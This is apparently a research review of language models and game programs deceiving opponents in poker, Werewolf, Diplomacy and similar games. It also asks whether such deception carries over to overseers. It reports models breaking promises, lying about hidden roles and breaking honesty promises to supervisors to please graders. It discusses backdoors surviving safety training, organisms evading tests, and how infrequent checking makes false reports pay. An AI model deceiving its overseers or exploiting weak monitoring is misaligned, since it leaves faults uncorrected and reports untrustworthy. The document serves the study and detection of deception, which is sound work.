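Models sometimes became more honest in later rounds without becoming more cooperative. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 broke 100% of their announcements in the first round of the dining game but only 6% in the second, because they had mostly stopped announcing that they would order the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one, so their payoffs stayed at about 2.

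The lies did the most damage in groups that mixed different models. Llama 4 Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. When one copy of Llama announced before four copies of GPT-5.2, it earned an average of 0.82 and they earned 2.37. With four copies of Claude, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama did even worse when it announced last, presumably because it had heard more false announcements to act on.

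The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the models to plan lies in advance. It had separate questions for the planned action and the planned announcement, which suggests that the two could differ. Each model also received its private plan again before choosing its action, so a model that had written a plan to lie was reminded of it. The researchers acknowledge that the written plans may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

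#### Threats and peace offers

Models also depart from their stated plans in simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models managing a nuclear crisis declared an action each turn before choosing one. Their choices matched their declarations about 70% of the time overall, 72–75% of the time for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 50% of the time for Gemini.

Language models seem to have learned not to trust diplomatic offers from an enemy. *Age of LLM* (2026) had 15 models play 54 one-on-one war games with hidden positions. The models made many diplomatic offers, but the other side accepted peace only once. The prompt encouraged them to seek victory, and peace meant a draw, so they had little reason to accept. Their distrust also fits the theory of cheap talk, which predicts that players with opposed interests, as these had, won't believe each other's messages.

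### Poker

Language models have been much weaker at poker than the specialised programs. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) compared several of them with CFR+, a faster version of the method behind Libratus. CFR+ beat them all in both limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, and Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. The models included GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are old enough that the result is weak evidence about current models.

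Some of the models' weakness came from bluffing too little. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI models at Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everybody's hidden hands and can bluff by bidding on digits they do not hold. o3 and GPT-4.1 worked out their bids from probabilities, never varied them at random, and generally treated bids as honest. Opponents could therefore infer much of their hands from their bids. Solly, an agent trained for this game, won 55% of 1,000 hands against o3.

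This failure to bluff is not evidence of honesty. A model can break a promise in the dining game just by picking the dish with the higher payoff. Bluffing well is harder because the player has to get the proportion of bluffs right.

Newer models have played far more poker. In February 2026, Kelly announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind was adding poker and Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform where language models compete. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament of 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between ten leading models of that month, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

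To measure skill, the tournament had each pair of models play 20,000 hands and repeat every series of deals with the cards swapped, which reduced the effect of luck. Both players saw each other's cards after every hand, even if one had folded, so a model could learn exactly how often its opponent bluffed, which people usually cannot do.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prompted the models to play the game-theoretically optimal strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent. Since optimal poker includes bluffing, a model that bluffed was following its instructions. The researchers chose this wording with the help of professional players, because a model without such an instruction might reasonably play for something else, such as protecting its money. Their main measure, chips won, does not show how much of the winning came from bluffs.

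*Poker Arena* (2026) measures bluffing as the share of aggressive bets after the first round that are made on weak hands, which is similar to the share of bluffs in the formula B/(P + 2B). A bet on a weak hand might be a mistake, so a language model also reads the player's reasoning and judges whether the bluff was intentional.

The resulting score rewards models for explaining their bluffs rather than for bluffing well. Pluribus, for example, bluffed successfully against professionals but wrote no reasoning for a judge to read.

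### Werewolf and other hidden-role games

Some games give a player little choice but to deceive. In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. Each night they choose a victim, and each day the surviving players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate someone. A werewolf who told the truth would quickly lose. In *Among Us*, impostors similarly hide among a crew.

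Language models usually lie when a game gives them a secret role that they benefit from hiding. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game in which a player secretly belongs to a "fascist" team and benefits from passing as a "liberal". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied about their role in every trial, and a group of mid-sized models lied in 90–100% of trials. Claude Opus 4 began one of its lies with "I'll address this directly and honestly."

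Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. Ten trials are too few to estimate its rate closely, since a model that lies half the time would lie in two or fewer of them about one time in 18. The study's smallest models were often too confused about their roles to play.

A rate of 100% in these games is less worrying than the same rate in the dining game, because here the rules require the lie as part of the role. A diner can announce the expensive dish and then order it. Hidden-role games show that a model is able and willing to lie when a game requires it, but not whether it would choose to lie if it could also play honestly.

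Game Arena's Werewolf tournament had about 31,500 games. The prompt told models to put their team's victory above their own survival, so a werewolf might sacrifice itself to protect its partner. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measure how much each model contributed to winning in each role, not how often it lied. They see the game as a safe place to study both deception and its detection, since every model plays both werewolf and villager across games.

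Winning such a tournament does not show that a model can deceive people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that contests between language models rate them only against each other. A model that fools seven others while playing a werewolf may be exploiting weaknesses that human players do not share.

Individual lies are also difficult to count. *WOLF* asks both the speaker and the other players to label each statement as deceptive or not, so researchers can compare what a model admits with what the others suspect. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of language models playing Werewolf in Chinese, takes possible signs of lying from earlier research but warns that this research does not establish that they measure deception by language models.

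### How much depends on the prompt?

Most of these experiments told the models to win or to earn as much as possible. None of the three studies of promises told them whether lying was allowed:

| Study | Goal in the prompt | Guidance on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues, Diplomacy | Control 18 supply centres and "expand aggressively" | None in the standard prompts |
| Shi and colleagues, one-shot games | Maximise the final payout | None |
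| *When Agents Lie*, repeated games | Maximise the final payout | None |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, poker | Maximise expected winnings | Asks for optimal play, which includes bluffing |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Werewolf | Put the team's victory above survival | The werewolf role requires concealment |

The studies of promises also did not test prompts that asked models to keep their word, so we do not know how much such an instruction would lower the rates of broken promises, or how much permission to lie would raise them.

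The wording of the prompt probably matters a great deal. Duffy and colleagues tried increasingly aggressive prompts in Diplomacy, the strongest of which described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". The share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit where it was fell from 59% to 24%. With the strongest prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. They did not report whether the models also broke more promises, but a model that attacks more often has more chances to attack an ally.

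In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models to lie. A model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small, using a method specified in the prompt. Lying succeeded in 11% of attempts. This figure measures how easily Mistral-Small was fooled, not how often the other models would have lied without the instruction.

Some models seem to have treated the goal in the prompt as permission to break their word. After announcing 0 fish and catching 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "maximizing my payout is the goal" and that the rules had no way of enforcing announcements. A person playing a board game might reason the same way without being dishonest elsewhere. Running the same games with a request to keep promises would show whether the models still put the payout first. It would not cost much, since *When Agents Lie* estimates that all 126 of its conditions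 cost about $1,685 in model provider fees.

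## Is deceiving an opponent the same as deceiving an overseer?

Players expect their opponents to bluff, even if they fall for a particular bluff, while an overseer who believes a false report was relying on it to be true. Some definitions of deception treat bluffing an opponent and misleading an overseer as the same act, and others distinguish them.

### Definitions of deception

Park and colleagues count systematically causing false beliefs as deception if it serves some end other than the truth. Their definition excludes accidental errors but covers a language model that repeats a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because the model was trained to predict text rather than to get facts right.

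The traditional definition in philosophy is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person deceives only if they intentionally cause a false belief that they know or believe to be false. Someone who passes on the wrong date in good faith has not deceived anybody in this sense.

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) had a broader view of deception, in which people could deceive unintentionally or by letting somebody go on believing something false. In their view, however, a liar must assert something they do not believe, in circumstances that they think justify the listener in taking them at their word, which makes lying "essentially a breach of faith".

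Chisholm and Feehan discussed Kant's example of a thief who grabs a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. They argued that if the man says he has none, he is not lying, because he knows that the thief has no good reason to expect the truth. Poker players also have no good reason to expect an opponent's bet to reflect the strength of his hand. A bet also isn't a statement, so a bluff isn't a lie even when it deceives people.

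#### A version for AI

It is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, got around this by defining both in terms of how a system would behave in different circumstances. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A system deceives a target about a claim if:

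- the system intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target has a false belief about the claim; and
- the system does not believe the claim.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting as it does, meaning that it would be content to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

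Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game that works much like a bluff. A signaller, which has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat. Its rival sees the choice but not the strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the rival does not attack, and another point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

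In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the rival attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because the rival attacks if it retreats. The rival is right not to attack a signaller that defends, since nine in ten defending signallers are strong.

When the signaller is weak, it meets all three conditions for deception. The rival acts as though the signaller is strong, and would attack if it knew the truth. The signaller defends to prevent that attack. If the rival were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. The signaller also does not act on the claim that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

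The rival has a "false belief" here even though it knows the odds exactly. Similarly, a poker player who folds to a pot-sized bet may know that one such bet in three is a bluff, and so may not be mistaken in the ordinary sense. But the player still has a false belief under this definition, because they act as if the other hand is strong and would have called if they had seen it. If the player calls instead, the bluff has not deceived them.

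Ward and colleagues' definition does not require a system to think about its victim's mind. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* separates deception that an agent learns by trial and error from deception that targets how others reason, and gives Cicero's tendency to withhold information as an example of the first kind. Ward and colleagues' definition can cover both. Apollo Research moved further towards a behavioural definition by replacing the word "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome", according to *Unmasking the Shadows of AI* (2024).

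### Consent to being bluffed

Many people would say that a poker bluff is deceptive but not dishonest, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that includes bluffing. The businessman Albert Carr used this idea in his 1968 essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* Carr wrote that bluffing in poker "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer" (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). He argued that the same was true of business, which he regarded as a game with its own ethics.

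Carr's argument is much stronger for poker than for business. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, accepts that a poker game usually affects only the people at the table. A business deal also affects customers, competitors and others who never agreed to anything, and many people have to negotiate as part of their job. They may expect lies without consenting to them. In an example Sherwood borrows from another philosopher, a person who has to live in a high-crime area does not thereby consent to being mugged. *The Moral Poker Face* similarly argues that everyday life lacks the shared knowledge that bluffing is part of the game.

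Sherwood also doubts that anybody can consent to being lied to. He imagines a salesman, Zach, who falsely tells a buyer, Abe, that other customers are interested and that his boss has ruled out a discount. If Abe had agreed that Zach could lie, Zach should be able to add "this may or may not be true" without changing anything. But then Abe would learn nothing from what he said. Zach lies because he hopes Abe will believe him, so they can't have had such an agreement.

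A poker bluff passes this test. The bettor in the earlier example could announce that a third of their bets were bluffs and still average 75, because the caller has no better response. A promise in Diplomacy does worse, since England would have had more reason to guard the North Sea if Cicero had added "this may or may not be true" to its promise to defend it. Diplomacy players accept the risk of being lied to, but each lie still works only on someone who trusts the speaker.

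### Five cases

The table applies these views to four episodes from earlier sections and to a fifth case, in which a coding assistant falsely tells its user that it has tested a program.

| Case | Park and colleagues' definition | Ward and colleagues' definition | Did the victim accept the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus bluffs and its opponents fold | Deceptive | Deceptive | Yes |
| DeepNash chases an 8 with a Scout | Deceptive | Probably deceptive | Yes |
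| Cicero promises to defend England in the North Sea | Deceptive | Deceptive if Cicero was not planning to defend England | Yes, though England also trusted Cicero |
| Cicero says it was on the phone with its girlfriend | Deceptive | Probably not deceptive | No |
| A coding assistant falsely reports that it has tested a program | Deceptive if this is a pattern | Deceptive if the assistant does it to win approval | No |

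Park and colleagues' definition gives much the same answer every time, so it cannot separate a bluff from a false report.

Ward and colleagues' definition of deception depends on facts that are sometimes missing. Pluribus meets it because a bluff has no purpose if the others are going to fold anyway. DeepNash's network does not change during a game, so a proper test would involve retraining it against opponents who never react to being chased. We don't know what Cicero planned when it made the North Sea promise. That is less important under Chisholm and Feehan's broader view, which also counts leaving England's false belief uncorrected.

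The girlfriend excuse was probably the least calculated of the five, but it is harder to justify by the players' consent than the North Sea promise. League players had accepted that others might lie about their moves, but had not accepted that an opponent might pretend to be human. Since Cicero was probably just imitating human small talk, the excuse is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", talk that is indifferent to the truth. Some philosophers would still call it a lie, because Cicero asserted it with no reason to think it true.

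### Four differences

Unlike chess, games with hidden cards or shifting alliances give a program a reason to deceive. But deceiving an opponent in these games differs from deceiving an overseer in four ways.

#### The victim is a rival

An opponent wants the program to lose and has good reason to distrust it, while an overseer is responsible for correcting its faults and has to rely on what it reports. A successful bluff wins a pot, but a false report to an overseer can leave a dangerous fault uncorrected. Pluribus could only fold, call or raise, so it could not make such a report.

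However, an overseer's interests can conflict with a system's training reward. Suppose a coding assistant earns reward when its user approves of the work. Both benefit from the user knowing the truth if the code is good, but if it is bad, the assistant earns more by hiding the flaws, which the user still wants to know about. This mixed-motive situation is closer to Diplomacy than to poker. Like an ally in Diplomacy, the user must decide how much to believe.

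A language model also has to work out who its opponents are, because the rules of a game, its opponents' messages and its user's instructions all reach it as text. Pluribus doesn't have to do this, so the distinction between opponents and overseers is much more reliable for a poker program than for a general-purpose model.

#### The rules permit it

A poker bluff breaks no rule, and people who bluff at cards can be honest elsewhere. People commonly apply different standards in different settings. Sherwood describes a study in which Triandis and colleagues (2001) surveyed 1,583 students in eight countries and concluded that people in every culture feel bad when they lie. Yet at least 80% of the students in each country gave a false figure when they had to state their factory's capacity in a simulated negotiation.

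These students knew they were in a simulation. The rules allow Pluribus and DeepNash to bluff, but that is not why they learned to do it. The programs have no way to distinguish what the rules allow from what goes unpunished. If poker banned bluffing but nobody enforced the ban, self-play would produce the same strategy, because the ban would not change who won the chips.

A language model can read the rules, which should help it tell the difference. It may still misjudge where deception is allowed, as people do. Carr applied a standard that poker players accept to people who had never agreed to play by it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned somewhat similarly in the fishing game when it noted that nothing enforced its announcement.

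#### The training pays for it

Training rewarded DeepNash for winning, which made any bluff that helped it win more likely, as its developers wanted. Developers of general-purpose models generally want honest answers and try to reward them, so bluffing by a game-playing program may seem to be weak evidence of how those models behave.

But training can reinforce deception that nobody wants. The reviewers' approval reinforced the robot hand's trick of hovering in front of the camera, just as winning reinforced DeepNash's bluffs.

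The arithmetic of bluffing applies here too. Suppose a system fails at a task. It earns nothing if it admits this and 1 if the overseer accepts a false report of success. If the overseer checks the report and finds it false, the system loses *L*. When the overseer checks a share *c* of reports, a false one earns an average of

(1 − *c*) − *cL*,

which is positive whenever *c* is below 1/(1 + *L*). This is the formula for how often a poker player should call, P/(P + B), with a pot of 1 and a bet of *L*. If the penalty is 1, the overseer must check at least half the reports to make lying unprofitable. If the penalty is 9, checking one in ten is enough.

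Real overseers may need to check more often, because these figures assume that a check always exposes a false report. The people who trained the robot hand did check, and were still fooled. Developers of general-purpose models can avoid deliberately rewarding deception, but the learning algorithm also responds to rewards they didn't intend.

#### The program gains nothing by misleading its developers

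Pluribus was trained to win chips, and what its developers, Brown and Sandholm, believed about it could not change how many it won. The same is true of DeepNash's wins and Cicero's supply centres. None of these programs could have gained by hiding its play from its developers, and there is no sign that any of them did.

This is not reassuring, because the programs had no chance to benefit from deceiving their overseers, just as a chess program has no chance to benefit from lying to its opponent. Poker is therefore a much better test than chess of whether a program will deceive an opponent, but no better a test of whether it will deceive an overseer.

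An incentive to deceive an overseer can appear as soon as an evaluation affects a system's future. Park and colleagues describe a simulated evolution experiment, reported by Lehman and colleagues in 2020, in which a researcher tested digital organisms and eliminated the ones that reproduced too fast. The organisms had no opponent to bluff, but they evolved to "play dead" during the test, reproducing slowly enough to avoid elimination, and to reproduce quickly the rest of the time.

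### Did Cicero's honesty training fail?

Cicero is the hardest case because its developers tried to make it honest with its opponents and only partly succeeded. Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to build honest ones.

Cicero did not deceive its developers, though, and they could inspect the intent behind any message. Park and colleagues accuse Meta of persuading *Science* to publish a falsehood about Cicero's honesty. If Meta's team overstated Cicero's honesty, the cause was how they defined and measured it, not anything Cicero hid from them.

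Nobody trained Cicero's planner to keep promises, so it is also not quite right to say that training for honesty failed. The dialogue model mostly described the current plan, as intended, and most of the broken promises this design allows would come from the planner later changing that plan.

Developers of other AI systems can learn from Cicero without assuming that its habits in Diplomacy would carry over. An assistant could have a component that accurately describes its plans and still mislead its user if another component changes those plans without the user being informed. Developers can also learn from what worked, because Cicero seems to have kept specific commitments at least as well as the people it played with.

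There is stronger evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. Unlike Cicero, these models concealed something from the process meant to correct them. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, whereas Cicero's developers were trying to avoid it.

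### How much does game deception matter outside games?

People who see little significance in Cicero's deceptions can point out that it only plays Diplomacy. Computer-controlled leaders in the strategy game *Civilization* also break peace treaties, and few people would call that a step towards dangerous AI. On this view, breaking a promise in Diplomacy is a move in the game, even though the promise is made in words.

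Park and colleagues argue that deception is no less risky in a system with only one use, because the research behind such a system can help others build deceptive products. They think an ethics board might have asked Meta to study cooperation with people in a collaborative game instead of one about conquest.

Starace and colleagues make a similar argument and propose a scale for how carefully researchers should handle work on deceptive AI. They base it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each project gets a score from 1 to 4 on five questions:

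- How many ethical principles could misuse violate?
- How severe could the harm be?
- Could anybody undo it?
- How many people could it affect?
- How vulnerable are those people?

The level is the highest score on any question. Solly, the Liar's Poker program, scores 1 on every question, and Cicero scores 2. Hubinger and colleagues' experiment is at level 3.

It makes sense to rate Cicero as riskier than Solly, because methods for gaining people's trust in conversation could be useful to a fraudster, while a false bid in Liar's Poker means nothing outside the game. But the same paper gives a reason to think that Cicero added little to this risk. It cites Hagendorff's finding that large language models could understand and induce deception without being trained to, although earlier, less capable models could not. If so, people can get a deceptive chatbot without Diplomacy research.

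The sceptics are therefore mostly right about the individual programs. Pluribus will never deceive anybody except at poker, and Cicero's methods have probably not made other systems much more deceptive. Park and colleagues are more convincing when they treat the games as a warning about training. A general-purpose model could learn to mislead its users the way the poker and Stratego programs learned to bluff, if its training happened to reward deception.

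Game results cannot show whether learning to deceive rivals makes a system more likely to deceive its overseers, because a model that deceives only when the rules allow it would play poker exactly the same way as one that deceives whenever deception helps it.

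## Can these games measure honesty that carries over to other settings?

Games can measure honesty that carries over to other settings only if researchers add features that poker, Stratego and Diplomacy lack. A useful test needs four things:

- The model gains something by lying.
- Researchers have a record of what the model believed or planned when it spoke, so that they can tell a lie from a mistake or a change of mind.
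- Researchers can vary the gain, because a model may keep its word only while breaking it pays badly, as the Learned Deviator did.
- Somebody has asked the model for the truth. Otherwise a lie may just be good play.

| Game | Gain from lying | Record of beliefs or plans | Varying the gain | Request for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Yes, and calculable in small games | Cards and betting probabilities, for programs such as Pluribus | Easy: change the pot or the bet | None |
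| Stratego | Yes, but hard to calculate | Pieces and move probabilities, but no plan | Hard: needs specially built positions | None |
| Diplomacy | Yes, when allies cannot hit back | Good, if researchers save intents or private plans | Possible: choose positions and partners | None in the rules, though Cicero's developers tried to build honesty in |
| Social deduction games | Yes, and one side can hardly avoid lying | Secret roles, but researchers must ask for beliefs | Hard when the role requires lying | None |

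Of the three games, Diplomacy comes closest to measuring honesty that carries over to other settings, because its players make promises in words and their allies rely on them. Bluffing is easier to measure in poker, but never bluffing there is a sign of poor play rather than honesty.

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and *Among Us*, researchers know who the impostor is but not what each player believes. Mirakhor (2026) built a version of *Among Us* in which the models report their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, to find out whether they win by deception or in some other way. A model that lies to the other players may also lie in these reports, or when it labels its own statements in *WOLF*.

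Researchers could easily add a request for honesty, which these games lack. Suppose a model plays poker for an owner, who asks after each hand whether it bluffed and pays a bonus for hands won without bluffing. The model then has a reason to lie to its owner as well as its opponents. An honest model would still bluff its opponents but would tell the owner when it had.

### A game with an honest option

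In the game *Four Bridges*, models can do well without deceiving anyone. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms have food and one is a "death room", and only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is the death room. An agent scores 2 for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, 0 for sharing it with more, and −1 for entering the death room.

Deceiving helps a little. If one rival enters the death room, the other three agents can each have a food room and score 2. If everyone avoids it, four agents have to share three food rooms and average 1.5 at best. But the informed agent can tell the truth and still try to claim a room for itself.

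The researchers put each of eight frontier models in the informed role 49 times. The models behaved deceptively in 73% of runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

These rates depend on a broad definition of deception that includes silence. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone to the death room, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Only one of the 392 runs fell into the category for false statements about a room or what the agent knew.

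In one of two variations that changed the prompt, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was. Deception fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers suspect that the other agents were pressing the informed agent to identify itself. But the number of runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information. Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42.

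Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 100% in the original game, but once others knew to ask, Claude mostly told the truth and Grok often lied. Direct questions therefore seem to reveal differences between models that don't show up in the original game. However, the questions came from rivals, not from anyone supervising the models.

In the other variation, the informed agent learned that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5's result changed much, from 100% to 76%. This variation raised the harm to the victim but did not change the informed agent's payoffs, so it does not show how the models would respond to a larger or smaller reward for deceiving.

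### Detecting lies in Diplomacy

Researchers have also used games to build lie detectors, since a game can supply many labeled lies. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published an early collection of messages from 12 games of Diplomacy between people. Players marked each message they sent as true or a lie. *UNIDECOR* (2023), a survey of such collections, notes that recipients also marked whether they believed each message.

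Senders marked 842 of the collection's 17,289 messages as lies. A detector that labeled every message true would be right 95% of the time, so precision and recall are more informative than accuracy.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for offers that seem too good to be true. The detector extracts the moves a message proposes, then uses Cicero's value network to estimate how each player would do if the sender kept or broke the deal.

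Suppose Italy promises to attack Munich and asks France to move an army out of Burgundy. The detector calculates three numbers, shown here with invented values:

- Bait is what France would gain by agreeing if Italy kept its word. If France expects a score of 0.20 by agreeing and 0.17 by sticking to its own plan, the bait is 0.03.
- Switch is what France would lose if it agreed and Italy then betrayed it. If France's score would fall from 0.20 to 0.12, the switch is 0.08.
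- Edge is what Italy would gain from France's trust when it attacks. If Italy would score 0.22 against a trusting France and 0.18 otherwise, the edge is 0.04.

A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Peskov and colleagues' neural network | 0.26 | 0.17 |
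| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Classifier with bait, switch and edge | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The new classifier flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19. Llama found more than twice as many lies but also raised 412 false alarms. The classifier's 95% precision is uncertain because it is based on only 20 flags. On a larger collection of games from Meta, human reviewers agreed with 73% of the classifier's flags.

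This detector missed 61 lies, 41 of which proposed no specific moves. It would therefore probably miss a false excuse or a vague promise of friendship, like the detector in the 24-game study of Cicero.

Bait, switch and edge measure a motive for lying, not what the sender planned. In the classifier's one false alarm, Germany kept a promise to Russia that it could have gained by breaking. Researchers could therefore also use these values to estimate how many of its promises Cicero could have gained by breaking. If Cicero also kept its word when the edge was large, its low rate of broken commitments would be much better evidence of honesty.

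### Detectors that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of lying in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. In principle, it can catch a lie that looks exactly like an honest statement.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

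Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained probes on the activations of Phi-4, a small open model, using examples from outside the game *Among Us*. These included pairs of prompts with instructions to be honest or dishonest. When tested on the game, one probe scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception.

The probe may partly have been detecting the impostor role rather than lying. Deception in these games correlated closely with being an impostor, and crewmates almost never lied. A probe that detected only whether a model was playing the impostor would do well in *Among Us* but would not help catch a coding assistant that misreports its work.

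The probes also failed on a set of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. A wrong answer in a list isn't necessarily a lie by the model, so this failure may be little evidence of how well the probes detect lies, but it does show that a high score in a game doesn't guarantee a high score elsewhere.

#### Do probes work in other settings?

Newer probes transfer well when their training data is varied. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games of *Among Us*, and labelled whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They tested probes on agents that had an ordinary task and a hidden side task the user had not requested.

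After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, or whether it was working towards a hidden task. They compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of these tasks. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 and used much more computation. The probes generally improved with more training data.

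In another test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. The visible transcripts had the same structure, but a probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

These results are encouraging for lie detection, but they come from a mixture of sources, and games are a small part of it. They do not show that a probe trained only on games would detect lies told at work. The probes are also designed to detect false statements, not Cicero's silence before an attack or a model in *Four Bridges* suggesting the death room without saying it is safe.

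A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents that use tools, and the probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. If a probe had the same rates as in the 1% case on 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 50 of them lies, it would catch about nine lies and raise about as many false alarms.

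Researchers may be able to detect deception in a model without being able to remove it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two internal features that detected deception well, but when they adjusted such features to make impostors more honest, the models either behaved as before or began to hallucinate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that deception can be detected but not controlled in some cases.

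Games may be more useful for testing detectors than for training them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests giving a lie detector to one of two equally good players. If that player wins more than half the games, the detector works, and researchers don't have to label any lies. They would still need to repeat the test in related games, because the detector might have learned a quirk of the first one.

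### Does deception learned in games spread?

A simple, direct test would be to train one copy of a language model on a game that rewards deception and another on a similar game that doesn't, then compare how honest the two are with users. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, or the reverse experiment of training a model on honest play and testing it outside games.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues did something close to the first half in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train several small models on games including Werewolf, Secret Hitler and Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to an evil team.

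Rewarding the models only for winning worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward fell from a peak of about 0.88 to about 0.38 by the end. More specific rewards worked better. One model's accuracy at identifying players' teams in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%, and models also learned to steer other players' votes.

The study measures how well the models play and how persuasive people find them, but not how honest they are after training. The models have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so giving them a standard honesty test before and after training would take little compute.

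There is better evidence that honesty can carry over *into* games. *Four Bridges* tested two existing methods for making models more honest, both developed outside the game, on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. One, steering, adds a pattern associated with honesty to the model's activations. The other fine-tunes the model to give honest answers even when its input has been altered to push it towards dishonest ones.

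| Version of the model | Runs with deceptive behaviour | Runs in which it had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 80% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% |

The model stayed honest even though it did worse in the game. It did worse partly because the other agents believed its warnings and often reached the food rooms first. *When Agents Collude* (2026) also found that general honesty training reduced strategic deception in settings the training had not covered.

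Training that rewards deception may make a model better at lying without making it lie more often. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the original model deceived in 51% of dialogues where it had an incentive to favour a business. Fine-tuning towards honesty lowered this rate to 40%. Rewards that favoured the business did not clearly increase it, but fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made the lies succeed more often. If the same happens with games, a test that counts only how often a model lies would miss the main effect.

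Other kinds of harmless misbehaviour sometimes carry over to other settings. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models trained on examples of cheating at tasks where the cheating hurt nobody. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some became misaligned more broadly. A poker bluff is also harmless, but it breaks no rule, whereas the training examples showed models exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. That difference might greatly affect what a model learns.

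### What general training suggests

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment that meets all four requirements for an honesty test, although it isn't a game. They tested whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, even when its developers want something else.

Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it could keep an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

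| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more responsive than the early one to what it thought would earn a reward, though someone who saw only the 9% would conclude that it was much more honest.

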